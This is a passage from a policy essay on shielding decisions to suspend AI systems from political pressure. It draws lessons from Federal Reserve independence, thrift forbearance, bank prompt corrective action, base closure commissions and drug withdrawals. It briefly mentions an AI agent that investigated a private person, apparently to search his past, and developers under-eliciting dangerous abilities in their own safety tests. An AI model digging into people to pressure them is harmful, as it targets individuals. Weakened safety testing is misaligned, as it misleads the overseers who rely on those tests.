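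Legal independence also doesn't reliably stop politicians from pressuring central banks. In *Political Pressure on Central Banks* (2021), Carola Binder used country reports written for businesses and investors to track political pressure on 118 central banks from 2010 to 2018. About one in ten faced reported pressure in a typical period, and nearly four in ten faced it at least once. Politicians mostly wanted looser policy, which usually means lower interest rates. Inflation tended to be higher where pressure occurred. The reports could include only pressure that outsiders had noticed, so the true figures are probably higher.

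For *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed* (2024), Thomas Drechsel used presidents' records to list their meetings and calls with Fed officials from 1933 to 2016. Richard Nixon had about 160 contacts and Bill Clinton had six. Most contacts are harmless, so to pick out pressure Drechsel used the months before the 1972 election, when documents and recordings show Nixon pushing the Fed's chairman, Arthur Burns, to loosen monetary policy. He then looked for the same pattern in the rest of the data, using a statistical model of how the contacts, interest rates, prices and output moved together.

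Drechsel estimated that six months of pressure half as strong as Nixon's would leave US prices about 8% higher. Output showed no clear gain and may even have fallen slightly. That fits the inflation-bias model, in which people who see a president pressuring the central bank expect more inflation, so there is no surprise inflation to create jobs. The 8% figure depends heavily on how Drechsel interpreted a single episode, and the early 1970s also brought price controls and the end of the dollar's link to gold. The Federal Reserve already had most of its present legal protections at the time, and they didn't prevent Nixon from influencing it.

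Public criticism can also have effects. *Threats to Central Bank Independence*, by Francesco Bianchi and colleagues, examines financial markets in the minutes around Donald Trump's first-term tweets against the Fed. On average, investors lowered their forecasts of interest rates, which means they thought the criticism might work. Similarly, if a president attacks a regulator who has promised to suspend AI systems, and developers stop preparing for a suspension, the pressure has done harm even if the regulator never gives in.

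### The attempt to remove Lisa Cook

On 20 August 2025 William Pulte, who ran the federal agency that oversees housing finance, published a letter accusing the Fed governor Lisa Cook of mortgage fraud. He said that in 2021, before she joined the Fed, she had claimed two homes as her main residence to get better loans. Less than half an hour later, President Trump wrote that she must resign. On 25 August he announced that he had fired her. No president had tried to fire a Fed governor before in the Fed's 111 years.

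Cook denied the accusation and sued. A district court ordered on 9 September that she could stay in office during the case, and an appeals court left the order in place. Trump had been demanding lower interest rates, and Cook says the mortgage accusation was a pretext. The Daily Record's *Supreme Court rejects Trump’s unprecedented bid to fire Fed’s Cook* (2026) quotes her as saying he tried to remove her "because I refused to bow to political pressure".

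On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for Cook by five votes to four, on narrow grounds. The law required the president to tell her the charges and evidence against her and let her respond before firing her, and he had not done so. The majority also rejected the government's claim that courts can't review whether a president had "cause". It didn't define cause, but said the bar had to be substantial and would depend on how serious the misconduct was and how closely it related to a governor's duties. Otherwise a president could use any past mistake as an excuse to fire a governor, and governors would know this when they voted.

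For an official who has to make a quick decision, the most useful part of the ruling may be the Court's holding that judges can keep a fired governor in office while her case continues. The government had argued that a governor who was wrongly fired could at most receive back pay after winning her case. An official whom the president fires on the morning of a shutdown decision needs to stay in office during the case, because a win two years later would come too late to affect the decision.

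The majority was too narrow to support a general defence of independence, but not all four dissenters thought the president could fire governors freely. *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that Justice Clarence Thomas thought the mortgage allegation was sufficient cause. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett objected mainly that the Court was settling difficult questions too early. The majority relied on the history of the early national banks, and on the same day the Court struck down similar protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

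Trump called the ruling "strictly procedural" and promised to act immediately, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Supreme Court says Fed's Lisa Cook can stay in her job* (2026). On 7 October he announced a three-person committee to examine the allegations. Ballard Spahr's *Trump Committee To Hold Hearing On Possible Removal Of Lisa D. Cook* (2026) lists its members as his economic adviser Kevin Hassett; Andrea Lucas, who chairs the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission; and Kevin Sonderling, the acting head of the government's ethics office. The committee must report its findings and recommend whether there is cause to remove Cook. Her lawyers say she described the second property as a holiday home when she applied for the loan.

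On 6 November both sides asked the judge to pause Cook's lawsuit, Raw Story's *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook* (2026) reports. The committee scheduled a closed hearing for 14 December 2026. Cook has refused to attend, saying through her lawyers that the process is unfair and its outcome predetermined, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). Her lawyer also said she had "no legal obligation" to appear, according to CBS News' *Fed's Lisa Cook won't participate in White House hearing without changes*.

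For-cause protection has kept Cook in office for more than a year, but it hasn't ended the attempt to remove her. The president can give her notice and a hearing and then fire her again. The courts would then have to decide whether the mortgage allegation, if true, is serious enough and close enough to her work to count as cause. Every other governor has also seen that a vote on interest rates may lead someone to search their old loan documents. An official who shuts down a popular AI system should expect the same kind of search, either by a rival politician or by an AI agent like the one that investigated Scott Shambaugh.

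### The investigation of Jerome Powell and his successor

The pressure on the Fed's chairman, Jerome Powell, came instead through a criminal investigation, which for-cause protection does not prevent. In January 2026 he revealed in a video that prosecutors had sent the Fed subpoenas and threatened an indictment over his testimony to a Senate committee about the cost of renovating the Fed's headquarters. CBS News' *Justice Department drops probe into Fed Chair Jerome Powell* reports that a federal judge threw out the subpoenas in March, finding that they were a pretext to make Powell vote for lower interest rates or resign. Prosecutors closed the investigation in April, two days after the US attorney in charge had said it was continuing.

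Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, probably had as much to do with that as the judge. Powell's term as chairman was ending in May, and Trump had nominated Kevin Warsh to replace him. Tillis had said that he would not vote to confirm anyone until the investigation of the Fed ended, so Trump couldn't easily keep up the pressure on Powell and also install Warsh. The Senate's power to confirm appointments therefore helped protect the Fed from prosecutors, although nobody had designed it for that purpose.

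The Fed's inspector general found no illegal conduct by Powell but criticised the Fed for failing to "effectively manage" the renovation, according to *Federal Reserve watchdog finds no illegal conduct from Powell renovations* (Parks and Halaschak, 2026). Attorney General Todd Blanche then said that his department would not reopen the criminal case (Brown, 2026, *DOJ says it won't reopen probe into Fed's Powell*). The renovation raised a legitimate question about public money, and a body that spends its own income without asking Congress needs somebody to examine its spending. An inspector general could do that without threatening to prosecute the person who votes on interest rates.

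Kevin Warsh has been Fed chairman since May. Trump expected him to lower borrowing costs, but the Fed raised interest rates in September, and economists expect it to raise them again on 8 or 9 December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says Fed chair Kevin Warsh called him* (2026). Trump said that he didn't blame Warsh for the September decision but that Warsh should have voted against it. A president can choose the chair without controlling the committee's vote, which is a good argument for giving shutdown decisions to a committee instead of one official.

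This doesn't prove that the legal protections caused the rate rise. Inflation had stayed above the 2% target, and anger about prices was one reason Trump's party lost control of Congress in November. Voters may later punish politicians who push for lower rates, so the Fed had some public support for raising rates. An official who suspends a popular chatbot might have no such support.

Warsh has also been less open than Powell about his contacts with the president. Trump has described several calls between them since May, including one on 3 December. The Fed publishes Warsh's calendar of scheduled meetings, but it has left out the earlier calls Trump described. Powell several times disclosed meetings with Trump and released statements about what they had discussed. Outsiders don't know whether Trump and Warsh discussed the December decision. Publishing a record of such contacts would take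 almost no effort, and without one outsiders can't tell a courtesy call from the kind of pressure that Nixon put on Burns.

### The democratic objection

If insulation works, unelected officials can do things that most voters oppose, and voters can't remove them for it. Jackson made this complaint in his 1832 veto, saying he was defending farmers, mechanics and labourers against the rich and powerful. The complaint has some substance, because higher interest rates help savers and hurt debtors. Milton Friedman, who strongly favoured low inflation, also opposed an independent central bank. In a 1962 essay, *Should There Be an Independent Monetary Authority?*, he argued that it gave too much power to a few people free of political control and made policy depend on their personalities. He wanted the legislature to set a simple rule for the growth of money instead.

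The usual reply is that elected legislators created the central bank, gave it its goals and can change the law. Congress could, for example, repeal the for-cause protection of Fed governors. But this reply would justify delegating almost anything, including taxation or the decision to go to war, so it can't be enough. In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, adds conditions that a task should meet before a democracy gives it to officials insulated from daily politics, and rules for designing the agency.

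### Tucker's conditions applied to a shutdown

Tucker asks that legislators be able to state the goal clearly enough for others to monitor whether the agency achieves it. An inflation target meets this test, but "Protect the public from dangerous AI" does not, because the agency would have to decide what the goal meant. Legislators could do better by naming a few harms, such as serious help with building biological weapons or a system acting outside its developer's control, and specifying what evidence is enough to act. The order that suspended Claude Fable 5 would fail the test because the Commerce Department never said what made the risk unacceptable.

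The public's preferences about that goal should also be reasonably settled, and achieving it should matter a great deal. Hardly anyone wants an AI system to help start an epidemic. People disagree much more about whether a company should withdraw a chatbot because some users have become too attached to it, as the arguments over GPT-4o showed. An insulated body that decided whether to withdraw such a chatbot would take a side in an argument that voters haven't settled.

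Tucker's next condition is a commitment problem, in which elected politicians would be tempted to abandon a policy they had good reason to adopt. Shutdowns fit this condition well. Congress set a deadline for TikTok, for example, and two presidents in a row declined to enforce it. But a politician who reverses course may have learned something, and the condition doesn't justify officials in ignoring new information. It best supports insulating shutdown decisions from politics when legislators have agreed on the trigger before they know which system will set it off and whose supporters will be angry.

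The agency's tools must be likely to work, and there must be experts outside it who can judge how well it uses them. Suspending a model will stop people from using it if it runs only on its developer's computers, but not if its weights are already on thousands of private machines. Tests for dangerous abilities are improving, but testers still disagree about what a model can do, as Amazon and Anthropic did about Fable 5. There are many outside experts, but a large share of those who understand the leading models work for the companies that sell them. An agency would have to fund independent research for years before it met this condition properly.

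Tucker's most demanding condition is that unelected officials should not make big choices about values or about who gains and who loses. A week-long suspension usually involves only a small choice of this kind. Permanently withdrawing a system that millions of people use to earn a living involves a large one, and so does deciding whether a model's own interests count against deleting it. Those decisions belong with a legislature, even if it makes them badly. Central banks face the same problem at the limits of their role. When they bought government bonds on a huge scale after 2008, critics said they were favouring people who already owned property and shares.

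Legislators also need the time and knowledge to oversee the agency's conduct and the law. The House members who wrote to the Commerce Secretary about Fable 5 asked sensible questions, but only after the suspension had begun. A committee can ask a central bank every few months why inflation is above target. It would have very little to ask a shutdown body that never shuts anything down, unless that body had to publish the cases in which it considered acting and decided not to. Those cases would also be the best evidence of forbearance.

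Finally, Tucker wants the officials to care about their standing for doing this particular job well, and society has to be able to give them that standing. Central bankers have colleagues around the world, a large academic literature, and a place in history if they defeat inflation. Somebody who suspends an AI system in time can expect much less recognition. Respect from safety engineers and other regulators might partly make up for that, but their profession is young, and many of its members will seek their next job at an AI company.

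One of Tucker's rules for designing an agency is that legislators should decide in advance what happens when an emergency takes it to the limit of its powers, so that it doesn't have to invent new ones or wait for a minister to call. For a shutdown, they could allow a time-limited suspension, as suggested earlier for cases like Fable 5, but require their own recorded vote for anything permanent. They would also have to choose what happens if they fail to vote in time. If the suspension lapses, the system's supporters only need to cause delay, as Jackson did with the Second Bank. If it continues, unelected officials have in effect made the permanent decision.

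## Closing failing banks and surplus military bases

Around 1990 the US Congress created two procedures that make closing an institution the default, so that saving it takes a deliberate, recorded step. One covers banks running out of capital, and the other covers military bases the armed forces no longer need. Legislators had been protecting banks and bases that mattered to their own states or supporters, while taxpayers across the country paid for the delay.

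### Lincoln Savings and the five senators

Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, take deposits and traditionally lend the money to people buying homes. Lincoln Savings and Loan, in Irvine, California, did this until 1984, when a property company run by Charles Keating bought it. Keating put depositors' money into undeveloped land, shares and risky bonds. Because the federal government insured the deposits, most savers had little reason to care how he invested the money, and taxpayers would pay if he failed.

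In March 1986 examiners reported that Lincoln Savings and Loan had exceeded the limit on direct investments, such as land and shares, by $600 million. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) had no part in the case at the time because it insured banks but not yet thrifts like Lincoln. In *Lincoln Savings and Loan Association of California*, FDIC chairman Seidman (1989) told Congress that if his staff had found the same thing at one of their own banks, they would have sought an immediate order to stop the hazardous operations.

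Thrifts had a separate regulator, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board. Keating lobbied it himself and sought help from five senators. He gave a total of $1.3 million to their campaigns and causes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Keating Aid and Acts by Senators Reported Linked*. Alan Cranston of California raised the most, $994,000, including $850,000 for voter-registration groups he had founded. The others were Dennis DeConcini and John McCain of Arizona, John Glenn of Ohio and Donald Riegle of Michigan.

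On 2 April 1987 four of the senators met the Board's chairman, Edwin Gray. A week later all five met the San Francisco officials who were examining Lincoln. The senators learned in these meetings that Lincoln was under criminal investigation, but Cranston and DeConcini kept helping Keating for two more years (Los Angeles Times, *Ethics Panel Says Cranston Broke Rules in Keating Ties*, 1991).

In May 1987 the San Francisco office recommended that the government seize Lincoln. Danny Wall, who replaced Gray in July, rejected the recommendation, postponed an inspection planned for September, and later took the case away from San Francisco. In May 1988 the Board signed an agreement that let Lincoln stay open. William Black, a lawyer in the San Francisco office, testified that Lincoln's attorneys and the Board's head of enforcement had drafted the agreement together, and that it allowed Lincoln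 to make more high-risk investments (the Los Angeles Times' *Top Regulator Blocked S&L Seizure, Panel Told* (1989)).

The Board finally seized Lincoln on 14 April 1989. The FDIC, which took over its management, found Lincoln insolvent by about $800 million and expected to lose between $1.5 billion and $2 billion. By 1991 the estimated cost to taxpayers had reached $2.6 billion, according to a timeline in the Los Angeles Times (1991). About 22,000 people who held uninsured bonds issued by Lincoln's parent company also stood to lose more than $200 million.

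### How far the senators caused the delay

The Senate Ethics Committee reprimanded Cranston in November 1991 for linking his fund-raising to his official actions. In one instance, Wall agreed in early September 1987 to put off the inspection, and Cranston's fund-raiser sent the senator a memo calling Wall's views "obviously good news to Keating" and suggesting that he ask Keating for $250,000. Keating's lobbyist delivered the money on 6 November. The committee found that DeConcini and Riegle had appeared to act improperly, and that Glenn and McCain had shown poor judgment.

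These findings cover the senators' conduct but not its effects. Warren Rudman, the committee's senior Republican, told the Senate that he had deliberately not addressed the effect on the Bank Board because it was irrelevant to whether Cranston had linked his help to contributions (Los Angeles Times, *Excerpts*, 1991).

Gray and Wall both testified that the senators hadn't changed their decisions, and Cranston relied on this in his defence. According to a witness quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Cranston’s S&L Defense Weakened* (1990), the committee's investigators seem not to have believed it. Gray's denial fits the order of events, since the San Francisco office recommended seizure just weeks after its staff met the senators.

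Wall's denial is harder to assess. He said the Board had no solid legal case in the autumn of 1987 and that Lincoln appeared solvent and well capitalized. But Darrel Dochow, whom Wall had put in charge of the case, testified that he sensed all three Board members wanted it "resolved on a friendly basis" (Los Angeles Times, *‘Trust Keating’ Policy Assailed by House Panel*, 1989). Wall had also met Keating three times during the investigation, so senators weren't the only people who could have influenced him.

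The senators had some respectable arguments. Lincoln had 740 employees and 140,000 depositors in California, and Cranston could cite a letter from an accountant at a major firm and a favourable report by the economist Alan Greenspan, who later chaired the Federal Reserve. Such expert opinions could mislead even an official who felt no political pressure. In terms of the earlier illustration, the expert opinions lowered the Board's estimate of p, the probability of harm, while the senators raised C, the cost of acting.

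The pressure probably lengthened the delay, mainly by making it easier for Wall to give Keating the benefit of the doubt. Nobody can say how many months it added. Wall might have hesitated anyway, because the Board's rules made Lincoln look healthier than it was. Even in July 1988, when examiners had classified $800 million of its assets as problems, they reported that it still met its capital requirement.

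### Forbearance across the thrift industry

Hundreds of other thrifts stayed open after becoming insolvent, and most had no senators working on their behalf. Interest rates rose sharply around 1980, so thrifts had to pay more for deposits while earning low rates on old mortgages. The FDIC's *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking* reports that 415 thrifts were insolvent at the end of 1982. Closing them would have cost about $25 billion, but the thrift insurance fund had only $6.3 billion.

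The Bank Board let insolvent thrifts stay open, a policy known as forbearance. It cut their capital requirement from 5% of insured deposits to 3% and changed the accounting rules to let them report more capital than they had. A thrift that sold mortgages at a loss could deduct the loss over ten years and record the part it hadn't yet deducted as an asset. A thrift that took over an insolvent one could record the amount by which the insolvent thrift's liabilities exceeded its assets as "goodwill". By the end of 1983, goodwill made up two-thirds of the industry's reported capital.

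These changes later constrained the Board itself. Because it based enforcement on reported capital, it had to wait until a thrift was insolvent even by the generous measure before acting. Meanwhile, the owners of an insolvent thrift had reason to gamble with insured deposits, because they would keep any winnings and had no capital left to lose. When the government tried to add money to the insurance fund in 1986 and 1987, the industry lobbied Congress against it. Resolving the crisis eventually cost about $160 billion, including $132 billion from taxpayers.

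Forbearance is sometimes justified. Many thrifts returned to profit when interest rates fell in 1983, and closing every insolvent one in 1982 would have destroyed some that could have recovered. But the Bank Board let insolvent thrifts expand into riskier business with very little supervision. The FDIC also gave some savings banks extra time, with much better results. It had enough money to close the worst ones and kept the others under tight control while they recovered. A regulator that leaves a doubtful AI system running could similarly limit its growth, for example by refusing to let the company give it new tools or connect it to more customers.

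### Prompt corrective action

In 1991 Congress tried to prevent a repetition with a procedure called prompt corrective action. It sorts banks and thrifts into five tiers by their capital, which is roughly what a bank owns minus what it owes. Capital absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer have to. As a bank drops through the tiers, its supervisor must take progressively stronger steps.

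| Tier | Capital as % of risk-weighted assets | Capital as % of total assets | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10 or more | 5 or more | No special restrictions |
| Adequately capitalized | 8 or more | 4 or more | Needs FDIC permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8 | Below 4 | Must submit a plan to restore its capital, limit its growth, and get approval for new branches and acquisitions |
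| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6 | Below 3 | Supervisor must also impose at least one stronger measure, such as a sale of shares, a merger or new management |
| Critically undercapitalized | Not used | 2 or less, on a stricter definition | Supervisor must place it in receivership or conservatorship within 90 days, unless an exception applies |

A safe government bond counts for less than a business loan in risk-weighted assets. Banks must also meet two ratios that the table omits, and a bank's worst ratio determines its tier.

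A receiver sells or winds up the bank, and a conservator runs it for the government. The supervisor can take a different action within the 90 days only if the FDIC agrees, and must document why that action would work better. That decision expires after another 90 days unless the supervisor justifies it again. If the bank is still critically undercapitalized after roughly a year, the supervisor must appoint a receiver unless the heads of both agencies certify that the bank is viable and the bank meets several other conditions.

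The 2% threshold is meant to close a bank while it still has some capital, so that the insurance fund loses little or nothing. A supervisor can also cite it when a senator asks for more time. The supervisor can still grant a temporary delay, but only by signing a document that investigators will read if the bank fails. If the insurance fund loses a large amount, the supervisor's inspector general has to review what went wrong.

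### Whether supervisors stopped waiting

Banks seemed to respond to the rules at first. Raj Aggarwal and Kevin Jacques found in a 2001 study that banks increased their capital in the 1990s without taking more credit risk to compensate. But the economy was also recovering, and few banks failed between the mid-1990s and 2007, so the rules had not yet faced a serious test.

Hundreds of banks failed after 2008. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the failed banks that had gone through the process because of low capital. It found that all of them had cost the insurance fund money, and that the fund's losses were about as large, relative to the banks' assets, as at failed banks that had not gone through the process. GAO blamed the reliance on capital, which often falls only after a bank's loans have gone bad.

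The inspectors general of the FDIC, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve similarly found that year that supervisors had generally closed critically undercapitalized banks promptly, as the law required. Supervisors had also noticed problems at many banks before capital fell, but had often been slow to use their other powers. In *When Time Is Not on Our Side* (2017), Rebel Cole and Lawrence White estimated that closing failed banks earlier would have saved the fund about $18 billion, more than a third of what the failures cost it.

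The law therefore seems to have reduced forbearance late in a bank's decline, when it left supervisors little choice, but much less early on, when they could still use their judgment. This is an improvement on the 1980s, when insolvent thrifts stayed open for years. But much of the money was usually gone by the time the law required supervisors to act.

Supervisors could also overstate a bank's capital themselves. In May 2008 IndyMac, a large California thrift, was about to drop out of the top capital tier. Darrel Dochow, a regional supervisor who had run the Lincoln case for Wall twenty years earlier, let it count $18 million that its parent company paid in May as if the money had arrived by the end of March. IndyMac could then keep taking brokered deposits without permission. It failed in July, costing the insurance fund more than $10 billion. The Treasury's inspector general, Eric Thorson,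 revealed the backdating in December.

### Silicon Valley Bank stayed in the top tier

Silicon Valley Bank was well capitalized by every official ratio when it failed in March 2023. It had bought long-term bonds while interest rates were low, and these lost value as rates rose. Accounting rules let a bank ignore such losses on bonds it intends to keep until they mature. At the end of 2022, the bonds it intended to keep were worth about $15 billion less than its accounts showed, a loss nearly as large as its parent company's entire equity of about $16 billion.

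Subtracting the whole loss, before tax, would have left about $1 billion of equity against about $210 billion of assets, or roughly 0.5%. That is far below the 2% at which a supervisor has to start closing a bank. The official measure did not include the loss, so the prompt corrective action rules did not require the supervisor to act.

The rule has a serious justification, because a bank that holds a government bond until it matures gets its money back and may never take the loss. Officials used a version of this argument in the early 1980s, when they said the thrifts were insolvent only on paper. But the argument works only if depositors stay. On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling other bonds. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

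Supervision was a problem as well as the capital rules. A Federal Reserve review led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, found that supervisors had failed to appreciate some of the bank's weaknesses and moved too slowly on others. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors could have acted on these findings without waiting for capital to fall. In 2024 GAO asked Congress to consider adding triggers that do not depend on capital, as it had suggested in 2011. These triggers would catch more failing banks, but would also lead supervisors to restrict some banks that would have recovered.

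A fixed trigger protects a shutdown decision from pressure only if the measurement it relies on changes before most of the harm is done, and if nobody with an interest in the result can improve the number without reducing the danger. A safety test for AI systems could fail each of these conditions. If a regulator tested a system once a year, the system could become dangerous months before the trigger responded. A developer that ran its own test could make too little effort to bring out the system's most dangerous abilities. An independent tester could remove that conflict of interest, but would then become a target for lobbying, as the thrifts' accounting rules did.

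### Waiting until after the election

Politicians can influence the timing of a closure even when a bank has no well-known patron. In *The Politics of Bank Failures* (2005), Craig Brown and Serdar Dinç studied large private banks in 21 emerging economies during the 1990s. About a quarter of the banks failed within seven years. Governments were much less likely to take over a failing bank or withdraw its licence before an election than after one.

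Brown and Dinç found that the pattern remained after they accounted for the state of the economy, each bank's finances, differences between countries, loans from the International Monetary Fund, and whether a new party had come to power. They concluded that politics helped explain why bank failures in a country tend to happen close together, because governments postpone several closures until after an election and then carry them out at about the same time.

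Countries with stronger institutions can have the same problem. Wai-Man Liu and Phong Ngo found in *Elections, Political Competition and Bank Failure* (2014) that American banks were about 45% less likely to fail in the year before an election for state governor. The effect was about twice as large when the governor's party also controlled the legislature. States fix the dates of these elections years in advance, so it's unlikely that the elections just happened to fall when banks were healthier. But governors might have supported weak banks in other ways, so the study doesn't prove that supervisors delayed closures.

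An official can usually postpone a bank closure by six months without announcing anything, so voters have nothing to object to. An AI regulator could delay a shutdown in the same way by repeatedly asking for one more test until an election had passed. A deadline for deciding, counted from the day a test result arrives, would make the delay visible.

### Why Congress could not close military bases

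By the late 1980s the United States had more military bases than it needed, but no major base had closed for about a decade. A 1977 law required the Defense Department to notify Congress before closing a large base and to study the environmental and economic effects. Legislators could use these requirements to delay a closure until its supporters gave up. Legislators also had some reason to distrust the department, because a president could threaten to close a base to punish an opponent.

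Members who all wanted savings could still fail to agree on a closure, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a hundred districts each have a base worth 5 to the district, and each base costs taxpayers 8, split equally among the districts. Closing one base leaves its district almost 5 worse off and saves every other district only 0.08. The affected member will fight hard to keep the base, and few others will think saving 0.08 is worth opposing a colleague.

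If thirty bases close together, every district saves 2.4, but the thirty that lose a base are 2.6 worse off overall. Before anyone knows which bases will be on the list, each member can expect an average gain of 0.9. Members who would never agree to close a particular base may therefore vote for a procedure that closes thirty. Kenneth Mayer made this kind of argument in *Closing Military Bases (Finally)* (1995), describing the commissions as a way for legislators to solve a collective problem by giving up control over the details.

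### The commission and the single vote

Congress authorised the first base closure commission in 1988 and revised the procedure in 1990. Under the revised procedure, the Defense Department first published its criteria for choosing bases, which gave priority to military value. The defence secretary then drew up a list, and GAO reviewed the analysis behind it. An independent commission, whose members the president nominated and the Senate confirmed, held public hearings and visited bases. It could change the list if the secretary had departed substantially from the criteria or from the military's plan for its future forces.

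The president then had to accept or reject the whole list. He could send it back once for changes but could not remove a base himself. If he accepted it, the closures went ahead unless Congress passed a resolution rejecting the entire list within 45 days. The president could veto that resolution, so opponents might need a two-thirds vote in both chambers. In 1994 the Supreme Court refused to review the president's approval of a list, after Senator Arlen Specter and others sued to save the Philadelphia naval shipyard.

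| Round | Major bases closed, by GAO's count | Vote on rejecting the list |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 16 | House, 43 for and 381 against |
| 1991 | 26 | House, 60 for and 364 against |
| 1993 | 28 | Senate, 12 for and 83 against |
| 1995 | 27 | House, 75 for and 343 against |
| 2005 | 24 | House, 85 for and 324 against |

Congress never rejected a list of base closures. A member whose district was losing a base could vote to save it and tell constituents so, knowing that the closures would still go ahead. GAO reported that the first four rounds had saved, after costs, about $29 billion by 2003 and would save about $7 billion a year from then on.

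The 2005 round was much less successful financially. GAO calculated that it cost $35 billion to carry out, rather than the expected $21 billion, and would save about $3.8 billion a year. Many of its measures moved or reorganised units, which required new buildings and saved less than closing a base. A procedure can protect decisions from local politics and still rely on inaccurate cost estimates.

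Communities could still argue with the commission, and sometimes they were right. In 2005 the Defense Department wanted to close Ellsworth Air Force Base in South Dakota and move its bombers to Texas. The commission removed Ellsworth from the list after concluding that the move would save almost nothing. Local campaigners could therefore get a mistake corrected, but they had to argue from published criteria, and the commission could not spare their base in exchange for a vote on something else.

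### Two depots and the end of the rounds

In 1995 the commission voted to close two large Air Force maintenance depots, McClellan in Sacramento and Kelly in San Antonio. Together they employed many thousands of civilians in California and Texas, which had the most and third-most electoral votes, and President Bill Clinton was up for re-election the next year. He accepted the commission's list of closures, but his administration planned to have private contractors continue much of the work at the same sites.

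Legislators from the states with the three remaining depots, which stood to gain the work, accused Clinton of breaking the agreement. GAO estimated that moving the work to the depots with spare capacity could save $182 million a year, and that most of this saving would be lost if the work were privatised in place. The administration's defenders replied that the commission had allowed for privatisation and that thousands of workers needed a gradual transition. Both bases closed in 2001.

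Clinton couldn't take the depots off the list, so he tried to preserve their jobs through how the government closed them. Congress had the same problem with TikTok because it set a deadline but left enforcement to the president. A business partner could similarly undermine an order to withdraw an AI system by continuing to offer the same model under another name, so the order would have to cover the model and its copies, not just a product or company.

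The dispute also damaged support for the procedure. When Defense Secretary William Cohen asked for two more rounds in 1997, many members of Congress said they no longer trusted the president to respect the list. Congress did not authorise another round until the end of 2001, and it postponed that round until 2005. Between 2012 and 2017 the Obama and Trump administrations repeatedly asked for another, and Congress refused each time, although the Defense Department estimated that about a fifth of its capacity was surplus. Members cited the high cost of the 2005 round, but they also had an interest in protecting bases in their own states and districts.

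Each commission had legal authority for only one round or a short series of rounds, so opponents could prevent further rounds by not authorising another commission, without having to defeat a list. Jackson similarly only had to block the renewal of the Second Bank's charter.

### Package votes and a single AI system

A package vote on base closures works because most legislators have no base on the list and share in the savings. A popular AI system, however, has users in almost every district, so there may be no unaffected majority. Stopping it lowers the chance of some future harm, but a legislator can't show voters that benefit as easily as a budget saving. Adding several safe systems to the list would only give more people a reason to oppose the shutdown.

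The base closure process is also too slow for AI shutdowns. A round took months of analysis and hearings, and the Defense Department then had up to six years to complete the closures. That gave towns time to find other uses for the land and attract new employers. If an AI system is helping people attack hospitals, a regulator may need to shut it down that day and could not wait to find enough other dangerous systems to fill a list.

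A package might suit slower decisions, such as a yearly list of ageing AI systems that government agencies should replace. Different agencies and suppliers would lose something each year, but all of them could benefit from having fewer insecure systems on government networks. For an urgent decision about one system, the published criteria and the default are the more useful parts of the procedure. A suspension could continue unless legislators voted to end it. But without a list to share the losses, members under pressure from the system's users would have much more reason to vote against the suspension than they had to vote against a list of bases.

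## Drug withdrawals under patient campaigns

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually rules on one product at a time, so it can't spread the losses over a long list as the base closure commissions did. Some people who lose a product are also seriously ill and believe it is keeping them alive. In 1977 Congress blocked the FDA's ban on the sweetener saccharin. In 2011 the agency withdrew its approval of the cancer drug Avastin for breast cancer, and the decision held. In 2025 it asked a company to stop shipping the gene therapy Elevidys, then dropped part of the request ten days later.

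### Saccharin and the rule that left no choice

When the FDA announced its plan to ban saccharin in March 1977, Americans had no other sugar-free sweetener, because the agency had banned cyclamate in 1969. Canadian researchers had found bladder tumours in rats fed a diet of 5% saccharin, and earlier rat studies had suggested the same risk. Under the Delaney clause of US food law, no additive counts as safe if it causes cancer in people or animals at any dose. According to American Heritage, FDA officials said they had no choice.

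Opponents calculated that the rats' dose was equivalent to 800 cans of diet soda a day. This memorable comparison is a weaker argument than it sounds, because researchers give animals huge doses to reveal risks too small to detect directly in a study of a few hundred rats. In *Sack Saccharin*, Park (1977) reports an FDA estimate that saccharin could cause 1,200 bladder cancers a year. Among about 220 million Americans, that is one case for every 180,000 people, too low a rate for an ordinary rat study to detect. But estimating a small risk from a large dose assumes that the chemical acts the same way at high and low doses, and in rats and humans.

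The Calorie Control Council, a trade group for makers of diet products, bought newspaper advertisements against the saccharin ban and urged readers to write to Congress. Many dieters and people with diabetes had their own reasons to object. Time reported that saccharin accounted for two of every three letters and calls to some congressional offices in a single week. Nobody can now tell which letters the advertisements prompted.

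In April the FDA offered to allow saccharin as a tablet or powder but not in prepared food and drinks. That didn't satisfy Congress. In November, its *Saccharin Study and Labeling Act* (1977) barred the health secretary from restricting saccharin for 18 months, ordered more research and required warning labels. Reason's *Saccharin Saga* quotes an Associated Press report that President Carter signed the act without comment. Congress kept extending the moratorium, and the FDA formally dropped its proposal in 1991.

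The Delaney clause itself survived. A Senate aide told Time that members dreaded "voting how much cancer is to be allowed in food". They could avoid that vote by delaying one ban and asking for more studies. Even a fixed trigger that is very hard to repeal can therefore fail to protect a particular decision if legislators can suspend it for one popular product.

Later research supported the campaigners by showing that high doses of saccharin damage rats' bladders through a process that doesn't occur in humans. The government's National Toxicology Program removed saccharin from its list of carcinogens, as Food Engineering reports, and in December 2000 President Clinton signed a law ending the warning labels. The campaigners could not have known this in 1977. If the FDA's estimate had been right, fourteen years of delay would have meant about 17,000 extra cancers. Congress was lucky, but it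 also handled the uncertainty fairly well by warning people of the possible risk, funding research and setting an expiry date for the delay.

### Avastin's two-day hearing

The FDA approved Avastin for advanced breast cancer on 22 February 2008 under its accelerated approval rules (Karst, 2011, *FDA Withdraws Avastin Breast Cancer Indication Approval*). These rules let a company sell a drug on early evidence, on condition that it carries out further trials to confirm the benefit. The first trial had shown that adding Avastin to chemotherapy delayed tumour growth. The later trials found a much shorter delay, and none showed that women taking it lived longer. The drug could also cause severe bleeding, heart failure and holes in the gut.

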